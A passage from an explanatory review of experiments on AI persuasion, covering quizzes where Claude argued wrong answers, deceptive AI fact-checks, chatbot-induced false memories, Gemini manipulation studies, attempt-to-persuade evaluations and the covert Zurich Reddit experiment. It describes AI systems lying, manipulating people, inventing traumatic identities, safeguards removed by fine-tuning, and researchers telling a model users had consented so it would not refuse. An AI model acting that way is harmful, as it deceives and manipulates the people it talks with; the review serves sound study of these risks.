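After the correction, participants rated only the theory they had discussed. The AI's arguments for that theory had also slightly raised their belief in other conspiracy theories, and it is unknown whether the correction reversed that increase. It may well have, if people concluded that they had been too credulous in general. The correction may also have contained mistakes. In Study 1, the model without safeguards conducted the debriefing conversations. When the same model argued against conspiracy theories, about 10 percent of its claims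 scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

Finally, nobody contacted participants again. This is the easiest gap to fill, because a follow-up would raise no ethical difficulty. Research ethics prevents a long follow-up of people who haven't been corrected, but everyone who had talked with the bunking AI had already received a correction, so a survey a week later would have left nobody misinformed for longer. It could have shown whether the correction lasted and whether the bunking group's belief had risen above the debunking group's.

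### Wrong answers in a quiz

Other researchers have had AI mislead people about less sensitive matters. For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans to either take an online quiz or try to influence those taking it. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a human persuader or with Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer.

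People who worked alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 55.1 percent when Claude argued for the wrong answer, and to 62.4 percent when the arguments came from human persuaders, who could win a £10 bonus for succeeding. When the persuaders argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4 percent with Claude and 78.0 percent with humans.

Participants knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that its help "may or may not be helpful". They did not know which questions the AI would lie about. The researchers instructed the AI to claim, if asked, that it was guiding participants to the correct answer, even though the Belmont commission wanted researchers to answer direct questions about a study truthfully.

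Most of the questions were harmless. Some tested general knowledge, such as the name of Darwin's ship, and others offered an invented alternative, such as a nonexistent painting by Edvard Munch. A third set asked for forecasts two weeks ahead, including New York's weather and Tesla's share price. In a follow-up study of 559 people with another model, DeepSeek v3, the researchers replaced the forecasts with questions on personal finance and conspiracy theories, including the claim that COVID-19 vaccines affect fertility. Accuracy was 75.3 percent among people working alone and 57.8 percent when the AI argued for the wrong answer.

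At the end, Schoenegger and colleagues told participants whether their partner had been a human or an AI and gave them the correct answers to all questions except the forecasts, whose outcomes were not yet known. This is more specific than a general notice, but it does not necessarily address the AI's arguments. Someone who had heard a false explanation of how a vaccine affects fertility would learn that the claim was wrong, but not what was wrong with the explanation. The missing corrections matter little for weather forecasts, but a participant could have acted on a bad argument about Tesla's share price.

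The quiz also involved a small material harm. The researchers paid £10 bonuses to the 50 most accurate people among those who had a persuader, so participants misled by the AI could lose their chance of a bonus, and learning the right answers afterwards did not restore it. But the incentive makes the result more convincing, because participants had a reason to resist bad advice and still followed it.

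The researchers did not measure how long the false beliefs lasted, but they found that people became warier during the quiz. Compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while compliance with its right answers did not clearly change. After participants had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude, they followed its advice on 60.5 percent of later questions, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. People can learn to distrust an AI that lies about half the time, so one that was honest for weeks and then lied once might be believed more often than this experiment suggests.

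### Misleading fact-checks

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested an AI that posed as a fact-checker. Each of the 1,192 American participants rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each statement, they saw the AI's verdict and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only a verdict, while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

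A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, and a misleading explanation added another 0.3. Belief in true headlines changed more, falling by about 1.7 points after a wrong verdict and by another 0.7 with a misleading explanation. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to accept a misleading explanation of why it was true.

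The headlines were about real political subjects. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides abortions, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", and the AI supported the claim by inventing a bus tour. Beforehand, participants read that the study was about attitudes towards information and AI, with no warning that the AI might mislead them. At the end, they read that all the feedback came from an AI and that some of it was "simply deceptive".

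That notice did not list the wrong verdicts. A participant who had seen about ten of them had to guess which ones they were, and might have come to doubt the ten correct ones as well. General notices have performed poorly in tests of debriefing, so many people probably left still believing some of the false claims. A specific debrief would have been easy to write in this study, because Danry and colleagues had chosen the statements and explanations in advance and could have shown each participant a list of corrections.

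Such a list, however, is only as accurate as the researchers' facts. One of their published examples treats the trivia statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the AI's explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so a debrief that followed the answer key would have misinformed participants who had just read a correct explanation.

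### False memories of a robbery

The experiments on conspiracy theories, quizzes and headlines all ended within a session, but the one that Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) report in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* lasted a week. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and told them the study was about what happens when people watch footage of a crime. Some participants then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

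A control group had no interview, one group answered the questions in a written survey, and another answered a scripted chatbot. A fourth group talked with a chatbot based on GPT-4, which commented on each answer. If someone accepted a false detail, the chatbot confirmed it and often elaborated on it. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this answer did not match the records. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

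All participants then answered questions about what they had seen. The table shows how often, on average, they accepted the five false details on the same day and a week later.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Chan and colleagues stress that false memories from the GPT-4 chatbot were as common after a week as on the first day. But the chatbot's effect relative to the control group fell by about a third, from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. The control group had more false memories after a week, perhaps because the questions used to test everyone's memory also mentioned the false details. Someone asked whether a robber had a tattoo may later vaguely remember one. Each group had only about 50 people, so both figures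 are imprecise, but a substantial effect clearly remained after a week.

The researchers could run the follow-up because they had not corrected the false details after the first session. If they had, they would have measured how well the correction lasted. The main article describes no debriefing at the end of the second session either. Elizabeth Loftus, one of its authors, had earlier shown with Greenspan that misled people tend to keep a false detail unless the debriefing names it, so the obvious remedy would have been to give participants a list of the five false details.

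### Serious falsehoods and long follow-ups

The four projects made different choices about how serious a falsehood to use and how soon to correct it.

| Researchers | False content | Warning beforehand | Correction | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | Information might be inaccurate | Rebuttal of each false claim | Minutes after the correction |
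| Schoenegger and colleagues | Quiz answers, some on finance and conspiracies | Advice might not help | Correct answers, except forecasts | Before the correction |
| Danry and colleagues | Headlines and trivia | None about deception | General notice | Before the notice |
| Chan and colleagues | Details of a robbery video | Cover story | None described in the main article | One week, uncorrected |

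The best evidence on how long an AI's falsehoods last comes from the only project that left false beliefs uncorrected for a week. Those beliefs were about strangers in a video, and they mattered little because participants had no decisions to make about these people. Belief in a conspiracy theory might last longer, because people keep encountering the theory elsewhere and it may suit their politics, or it might fade faster, because they also meet people who dispute it.

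Review rules do not explain why the corrections differed so much. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's committee handled the robbery study and judged both the misleading fact-checks and the conspiracy experiments exempt, so neither exempt team had to debrief participants. One of them wrote a few sentences admitting that some feedback had been deceptive, while the other built a second AI to rebut the first. How well participants recovered from being misled depended largely on what each team chose to do.

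## How harmful persuasion is measured without real harm

No review board would approve an experiment on how often an AI can talk people into overdosing or committing assault, because researchers could not undo the harm afterward the way they can correct a false belief about a robbery video. Researchers who study such risks therefore give participants invented stakes, count how often a model tries to persuade instead of how often it succeeds, or replace the participants with simulated ones. Each method protects people by measuring something other than the harm itself, so researchers need a further argument to connect the result to real danger.

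### Invented stakes

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, one for each combination of three topics and three countries, with 10,101 participants in all. Google DeepMind's internal review board, the Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, supervised the work.

The researchers ruled out real harm for ethical reasons, but they also had a scientific reason to study small effects, since slight harms to individual users could add up to a large harm across a society.

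| Topic | What participants chose | What they seemed to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a policy, such as a high-speed railway | Part of their bonus, as a donation to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split pretend money between a safe fund and a risky one | An extra bonus of about $1 |
| Health | Which of two supplements to prefer, the stronger one having more drawbacks | Part of their bonus, in exchange for a trial supply |

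The policies were real, but the researchers invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups. They told participants not to leave the browser window, which kept them from looking up the groups and finding that none existed. In the finance studies, participants could keep the extra bonus or invest it. They believed that a replay of past market data would double an invested bonus, halve it or leave it unchanged, and learned in the debriefing that no replay had taken place.

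About a third of the participants read one-sided cards. Another third talked with a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions not to deceive or invent information. The rest talked with a version the researchers had told to use specific manipulative tactics. The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the promoted one.

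| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make an effect look larger than it is. In finance, 327 people switched and 175 did not after talking with the AI told to manipulate, so the odds of switching were 327/175, or 1.87. In the card group they were 153/282, or 0.54. The first figure is 3.4 times the second, although the share of people who switched did not quite double. Counting switches is also crude, because someone who moved from 49 to 51 on the 100-point scale counts as having switched, while someone who moved from 5 to 49 does not.

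Gemini influenced participants less on health than on the other topics, perhaps because its built-in safeguards kept it close to the information it had been given. Participants also found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. The health cards, written as reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive, so Gemini had less room to improve on them.

The AI also affected what people did with their money, but the effect was clear only in finance, where 62 percent of those who had talked with the manipulative version invested their extra bonus, compared with 52 percent of the card group. This measure appears to count money staked on any mix of funds, including a mix the AI had argued against, so some of the difference may come from people feeling more confident after discussing investments at length. On policy and health, the differences in money given up were small enough to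 be due to chance.

These results show that Gemini could steer people's choices, but not that it could lead them into harmful ones. In some conversations it argued for the safe fund, and a participant who followed that advice was arguably no worse off. Applying the results to real harm means assuming that people protect their savings or health about as well as they protect a small bonus. Many people would check advice more carefully before risking their savings. Others, such as someone deep in debt, might be easier to mislead than a financially comfortable volunteer with only a small bonus at stake.

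### Manipulative tactics and their success

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) from how much it changes what people believe or do (its efficacy). To measure propensity, they had a language model search Gemini's replies on public policy for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the researchers told Gemini to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when they gave it only a hidden goal.

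The exact rates are uncertain because manipulation is hard to label. The language model correctly labelled about 95 percent of clear, expert-annotated examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57 percent of the time on a set made up largely of borderline cases. Even so, the gap between 30.3 and 8.8 percent is probably too wide to be caused by labelling errors.

The version of the AI told to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other version, but on public policy the two did not differ significantly on any measure of belief or behaviour. The instruction did make the AI more effective in some other tests, such as getting people to switch supplements.

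People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. Still, they are a reason not to treat a count of manipulative replies as a measure of how many people a model would manipulate.

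The study left out the most dangerous subjects, such as terrorism and child safety, which Google DeepMind tests separately. In the company's post *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) also cautions that behaviour in a controlled laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The company is exploring how it could ethically test manipulation in higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs.

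### Counting attempts

Researchers can test a model on extreme topics if no person takes part in the conversation. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, did this with their Attempt to Persuade Evaluation. They define an attempt as content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. The test has four steps:

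1. The researchers instruct the model to persuade a user of a statement. They wrote 600 statements with an AI's help, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as murder and human trafficking.
2. GPT-4o plays the user, who begins with a belief in the statement of between 0 and 20 out of 100.
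3. A second copy of GPT-4o labels each of the model's messages as an attempt or not, and another model identifies refusals.
4. The researchers calculate the attempt rate, which is the share of conversations in which the model tries to persuade in the direction it was told to. Their main results use its first reply.

To check GPT-4o's labels, three researchers classified a sample of the messages, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority label 84 percent of the time. But when the researchers instructed models to persuade at one of 100 levels of intensity, GPT-4o identified the level no better than chance. The evaluation therefore records whether a model tried to persuade but not how hard it tried.

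GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 plainly harmful statements. When Kowal and colleagues asked it to help with the same acts directly, it refused every time. OpenAI's safeguards evidently blocked help with a crime much more reliably than encouragement to commit one. The researchers then removed the safeguards by fine-tuning GPT-4o, or training it further, on their own examples. Its rate of persuasion attempts rose to between 93 and 100 percent, depending on the type of harm.

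According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a report from FAR.AI, which led the work, several newer models made far fewer persuasion attempts after the researchers had shown their results to the companies. But Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for plainly harmful acts, Gemini 3 Pro did so nearly every time, up from 35 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

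Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate also depended on how the researchers ran the test. It fell to 75 percent when they removed two sentences from the instructions, one of which told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. The rate was about 90 percent when the model was set to reason briefly before answering and about 25 percent when set to reason at length. An attempt rate therefore describes a model under particular instructions and settings.

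### Why willingness is not success

The evaluation scores a clumsy attempt at persuasion the same as a skilful one. When GPT-4o-mini was told to promote hitting strangers with a wrench, it called such an attack "a necessary, albeit extreme, wake-up call". This counted as an attempt, though the argument would probably persuade almost nobody. A patient, sympathetic message to someone already considering violence would be far more dangerous but get the same score.

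A low attempt rate is more informative than a high one. If a model never argues for violence when told to, its skill at persuasion hardly matters in that situation, whereas the harm from a model that always does so still depends on how good its arguments are and who reads them. Even a rate of zero applies only while the model's safeguards are in place, and fine-tuning can remove them, as it did with GPT-4o.

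The evaluation also does not show what a model does without instructions to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on truthful arguments about harmless topics. After fine-tuning, the model made more unprompted attempts to persuade in every category except controversial issues. A developer who trains a model to sell or campaign might therefore also make it more likely to promote harmful ideas. *APE*, a version of the original evaluation in the public test library Inspect Evals, includes a control condition without the instruction to persuade, which would help researchers look for this effect.

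The two kinds of evidence on Gemini 3 Pro can be read very differently. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which informed the model's release, found no significant increase in manipulative success over earlier models. In their 2026 update, Kowal and colleagues respond that the average odds of changing people's beliefs had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the estimates were too imprecise for the increase to be significant. They think Gemini 3 Pro was most likely better at persuading as well as more willing to try. That is a reasonable guess, but only a larger experiment with people could confirm it.

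### Building a simulated persuadee

A simulated persuadee is a language model or statistical model that stands in for the person being persuaded. The simplest kind is a language model told to play someone with particular traits. Akbulut and colleagues varied how knowledgeable and how resistant to advice theirs were. Because no person would read the conversations, they could prompt Gemini to be more adversarial than was acceptable in their human studies.

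Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5 percent of its replies to simulated participants when told to manipulate, and in 22.3 percent when given only a hidden goal. Both rates are more than twice those found with people. Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated participants' behaviour probably raised the rates, though any harsher instructions could also have contributed. Simulated users can distort even a count of how often a model attempts manipulation.

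A simulation that predicts whether persuasion will succeed is harder to build, because the simulated person's beliefs must change as a real person's would. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, first recorded how people's beliefs change during a conversation by asking participants to rate a statement after every message from GPT-5. Of the 84 people whose ratings they analysed, 44 barely changed their ratings, while 40 changed them a lot early on and then partly reverted.

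The researchers then built a simulated persuadee around a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities. For example, suppose the statement is "Social media are making people stupid" and the only related belief is that short videos reduce attention span. With invented numbers, a simulated person might give the statement a probability of 0.8 if short videos do reduce attention span and 0.3 if they do not. If the person thinks there is a 40 percent chance that they do, belief in the statement is:

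0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.50

If the AI then raises that chance to 60 percent, belief in the statement rises to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.60, even though the AI never mentioned stupidity. The real networks covered 27 statements, each with between three and four related beliefs on average.

At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into separate claims and estimates which beliefs each claim supports or undermines, and how strongly. The network updates its probabilities, giving more weight to the kind of appeal, such as logic or emotion, that this simulated person responds to. A language model then writes the person's reply to fit the new beliefs.

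Moore and colleagues compared this design with ordinary language models playing the same role. They included a deliberately bad persuader that only repeated that the statement was true or false. Ordinary simulated persuadees moved more in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, while the network moved less. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 shifted an ordinary simulated persuadee by less than 1 point out of 100, and repetition shifted it by 89.

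Of six persuaders, the one that only repeated itself ranked first or second with the ordinary simulations and last with the network. A developer who relied on an ordinary simulation could therefore conclude that a model was harmless because it lost to a persuader that offered no arguments.

### Checking simulations against people

The network's resemblance to people is less certain. A language model rated how human the conversations seemed, giving the network 81 out of 100, real people 80 and ordinary simulations about 64. These ratings measure only how human the transcripts look to another language model, so they do not show whether the network predicts what people will believe.

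Moore and colleagues also used data from 76 people to test whether the simulations could predict the beliefs of individuals who had started from similar positions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network and about 0.145 for the ordinary simulations. Predicting each person's belief from that of another person with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151. The differences are tiny, and the test covered only one statement, so the researchers treat it as a pilot. A simulation may also have a lower error than the human comparison just by giving typical answers, because any one person can be unusual.

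In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six language models then each simulated every participant, using that person's demographics, personality and starting opinion.

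Five of the six models showed no overall bias towards one side, but their predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The opinions they predicted changed more often than people's real opinions did, but by smaller amounts, and most models gave too many neutral answers. This is a serious flaw for research on extreme persuasion, where the danger comes from the few people who change a great deal.

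The models' predictions also depended on having each person's real starting opinion, and they failed when the models had to infer it from demographics and personality. Because people often did not change their minds at all, a real starting opinion reveals much about the final one. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors could build up in longer simulations, because each round would begin from beliefs the model had already got slightly wrong.

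Models did worse still when they had to judge whether a particular argument would work. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. One reply in each pair had earned this mark and the other had not. Eight language models played the original poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

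Some of these errors may come from the forum data, since a person can be persuaded by a reply and never mark it. But Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another much more than with people, so random gaps in the data cannot explain all of the errors. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A simulation with this bias would underestimate how persuasive an AI is when it frightens or flatters people.

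These studies could measure a simulation's errors because they had human answers to compare it with. Researchers cannot ethically collect such answers for persuasion towards suicide or murder, so a simulation that worked well on penalty shootouts could fail on suicide without anyone noticing. Language models are also trained to reject harmful ideas, so a simulated user may resist them more firmly than a vulnerable person would. Researchers could test simulations on increasingly sensitive but still permissible topics. If the errors grew as the topics became more sensitive, that would be a reason to distrust predictions about more dangerous ones, but steady accuracy would not guarantee that those predictions were correct.

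### Dangerous medical choices, violence and self-harm

Invented stakes are most useful for medical choices, because people sometimes choose between unfamiliar treatments based on a short description. Experiments like the supplement studies can show which models or instructions steer such choices most, but not whether an AI could persuade someone to give up a medicine that keeps them well. That person also has a doctor's advice and their own experience to go on. An attempt test can show whether a model would argue against the medicine. Researchers could check a simulation against the results for invented supplements before applying it to real drugs, though they would still have to assume that people make both decisions the same way.

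For violence, attempt tests provide the best evidence. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that developers can almost eliminate a model's willingness to argue for it, at least when nobody has tampered with the safeguards. Kowal and colleagues reason that such arguments could succeed, because AI has changed people's minds about conspiracy theories, vaccination and voting. That makes some risk plausible, but nobody knows how often the arguments would work. Even without ethical limits, an ordinary experiment might miss the effect. If an AI could push one person in 100,000 to violence, a study of 10,000 people would most likely find no cases, yet the same AI talking to 10 million people would produce about 100 cases.

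Self-harm is harder to study with any of these methods. Researchers can learn little about someone in despair from participants losing a small bonus. The five kinds of plainly harmful act that Kowal and colleagues analysed all involve harming other people, although their software lets researchers add new topics. A simulation would have to imitate a person in crisis, but current models cannot reliably infer even an ordinary person's opinion of weight-loss drugs from a personality profile.

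Researchers can ethically test whether an AI helps people move away from self-harm, and could check a simulation against those results. But a simulation that predicted them accurately could still be wrong about persuasion toward self-harm. In one test by Moore and colleagues, a simulated persuadee moved by 92 points out of 100 when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote, and did not move when it argued the opposite.

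## Covert field experiments

In a covert field experiment, researchers study people in their ordinary surroundings without telling them. This removes the effect of knowing that one is being studied, because people arguing on a forum aren't being paid to take part or trying to please a researcher. They can also stop reading a reply after the first line, and they see the AI's argument among those of other users.

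In a covert field experiment, the AI can also pass for a person. Forum users mostly assume they are arguing with another user, and a propagandist with fake accounts would rely on that assumption. Researchers can also hide the AI's identity in a laboratory study, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, but people who sign up for a study have reason to wonder whether they are talking to an AI.

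Covert tests are still subject to selection bias, because the users of one forum are not a cross-section of the public. Researchers also can't ask people to rate their views before and after a message without revealing the experiment, so they have to rely on traces that people leave anyway, such as posts, votes and awards.

### Facebook and Montana

For one week in 2012, Facebook changed the mix of posts that about 690,000 users saw, to test whether emotions spread through a social network. According to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), seeing more or less positive content slightly changed what people posted. Facebook had not asked the users for permission, and the published results caused an outcry in 2014. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* recounts that Facebook defended the research as important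 but later admitted it had conducted it in the wrong way. Cornell University, which had researchers on the project, had decided that its review board did not need to examine the experiment because Facebook ran it.

In the other case from 2014, political scientists at Stanford and Dartmouth mailed about 100,000 Montana voters a leaflet that placed candidates for the state's supreme court on a scale from liberal to conservative. The election was officially non-partisan, and the researchers wanted to know whether the information would affect turnout. The leaflet carried the state seal, although the state had nothing to do with it. Both universities apologised to voters, and in 2015 a state official found that the mailing had broken campaign rules. If such a leaflet changes the result of an election, it affects everyone in the state, including people who never received one, and debriefing voters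 afterwards does not let them change their votes.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, an anonymous team linked to the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The mark that authors there give to a reply that changes their view is called a delta, written ∆. The team described the experiment in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View*, while it was still running. The procedure had five steps:

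1. A language model screened new posts and dropped those that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and reading difficulty.
3. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies.
4. Another model chose the best reply in a knockout tournament.
5. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, usually close to 15 minutes. The team says that a researcher reviewed every comment.

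In the generic condition, the models received only the title and text of the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as inferred by another model from the author's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers generated replies with a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

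The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded posts that were later deleted, which left 478. The table shows how often a comment earned a delta.

| Comments | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The team concluded that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The team also compared the AI with individual users who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year. The personalised version had a higher success rate than 99 percent of these users and 98 percent of the experts, defined as those who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

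### Reading the success rates

The comparison between the AI conditions is the most reliable part of the result because the researchers randomly assigned posts to them. Personalisation added 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Profiling users was among the most intrusive things the team did, and it brought no clear gain in persuasion. The community-aligned version did noticeably worse, but it used a single fine-tuned model while the others drew on three, so the difference may not be due to its imitation of the forum's style.

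The comparison with people is much weaker, partly because the team dropped 55 percent of the posts after the AI had commented on them. Deletion may depend on whether the author changed their mind. The forum's moderators remove posts whose authors seem unwilling to reconsider, and authors who dislike the replies may delete their own posts. Suppose the AI comments on 100 posts and earns 8 deltas. If 55 posts without a delta then disappear, the success rate rises from 8 percent to 18 percent, although the AI has persuaded nobody else.

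That example is close to what may have happened. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI earned roughly 70 deltas on the 478 remaining posts. If none of the deleted posts produced a delta, the rate over all 1,061 posts would be 6.6 percent. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or 7.7 percent. Both rates are more than twice the human rate but well below six times it. It is unclear from the abstract whether the human rate also excludes deleted posts. If it does, the original comparison is fairer than these figures suggest.

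Human users also differ from the AI in ways unrelated to persuasive skill. They choose which posts to answer, often write in haste and may arrive after someone else has made the best point. The AI answered only posts that passed its filter, and it submitted the best of 16 drafts soon after each post appeared. The researchers report that their results held after adjusting for response time, and the comparison with experts partly addresses the problem of haste, but neither replaces random assignment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, by contrast, the researchers kept human persuaders logged in alongside the AI and randomly assigned each participant on arrival.

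A delta is also an imprecise measure of persuasion, because the change of view may be small and some authors may award one out of courtesy. Nobody asked these authors a week later whether they still held the new view. The AI may also have collected deltas that would otherwise have gone to people. For example, if it earned 18 deltas on 100 posts, and 15 of those authors would soon have been persuaded by the same argument from another user, it changed only three additional minds. To measure this, the researchers could have left a random set of posts without an AI comment and compared how many authors in each group awarded a delta to anyone.

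The experiment is good evidence that AI comments could persuade some users who thought a human had written them, and could do so more often than the average comment. It cannot show how much informing participants would have changed the effect, because no laboratory study has measured persuasion in deltas.

The abstract also reports that no user raised concerns that the comments came from an AI. Reddit, however, had removed most of the accounts for violating its terms of service. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go*, count 34 accounts, and the moderators' later list of those still active contained only 13.

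### Invented identities

The AI accounts often argued from experiences they could not have had. CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the announcement in which the forum's moderators revealed the experiment, lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one comment, the AI described being targeted at 15 by a 22-year-old woman.

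Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the AI's comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In 657 of them, or 42.9 percent, the AI falsely claimed a social, professional or personal identity in the first person. These claims ranged from the mundane, such as working in technology, to the traumatic. In 46.1 percent of the comments, the AI referred to a characteristic of the person or group it was addressing, such as their age, religion or politics. Such a claim, such a reference or both appeared in 67.2 percent of the comments.

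The AI appealed to personal experience in 64.7 percent of comments, but to qualifications or training in only 3.9 percent. It cited outside sources, such as laws or research reports, in 74.8 percent. Earlier studies cited by Jaidka and Ahmed found that human commenters on the forum make far fewer claims to authority, though these studies did not cover the same threads. A language model labelled the comments. The researchers checked 100 of its decisions about identity and found no systematic errors.

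The released comments do not show which condition produced each one, so readers cannot tell from them whether the personalised version invented more identities than the generic one, or whether its success depended on those identities. The 18 percent result is more relevant to fake accounts than to ordinary chatbots, because an AI that may pose as an abuse survivor has a means of persuasion that a visibly labelled chatbot lacks.

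The researchers had also lied to the AI. In the instructions for profiling users, reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data" and that it should therefore not worry about ethics or privacy. They presumably feared that the model would otherwise refuse.

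### The committee's advice and the aftermath

According to the extended abstract, the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university describes the committee's role as advisory. In April 2024, the committee considered a single application covering four studies, of which only the Reddit study used AI bots. The project as a whole was about reducing political polarisation, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". 404 Media reports that the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

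The researchers informed nobody until they had finished, and they broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. The committee had considered arguments based on values, but according to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. The researchers cited a provision that lets a group apply before it has fully defined each study. Under such a provision, a committee may give its opinion on a plan that is very different from the eventual experiment.

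On 17 March 2025, the researchers wrote to the moderators to disclose the experiment and apologise for breaking the rules. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication. The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that future studies would face stricter scrutiny. But the university considered the risks minimal and the insights important, so it thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

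The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Within days the researchers apologised more fully and decided not to publish. One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

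Because of that decision, the team never put a full paper through peer review, where others could have asked about the deleted posts. Copies of the abstract were already circulating, so the success rates are now widely known, but outsiders have no good way to check them.

The formal inquiries have produced little public information. The university promised a detailed investigation but disclaimed responsibility, telling Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning to the principal investigator, unless the two were different people. Zurich's data protection commissioner had not opened a formal probe when Swissinfo spoke to her in 2025, because she did not yet know whether to investigate the university or individuals. The contents list of her office's report for that year, on datenschutz.ch,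 has no heading about the experiment. The university does not appear to have announced the outcome of its investigation, nor Reddit the outcome of its legal demands.

### When researchers may skip consent

The researchers argued that the topic was too important to leave untested and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. In a later Reddit comment quoted by The Atlantic, they wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary" to test persuasion ethically in realistic scenarios, because real manipulators do not announce themselves. They also said that they had reviewed each AI comment for harm and that people come to r/ChangeMyView to hear arguments against their views.

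The last point has some merit. Unlike most targets of propaganda, these users had invited persuasion, but only from other people and under forum rules that barred undisclosed AI.

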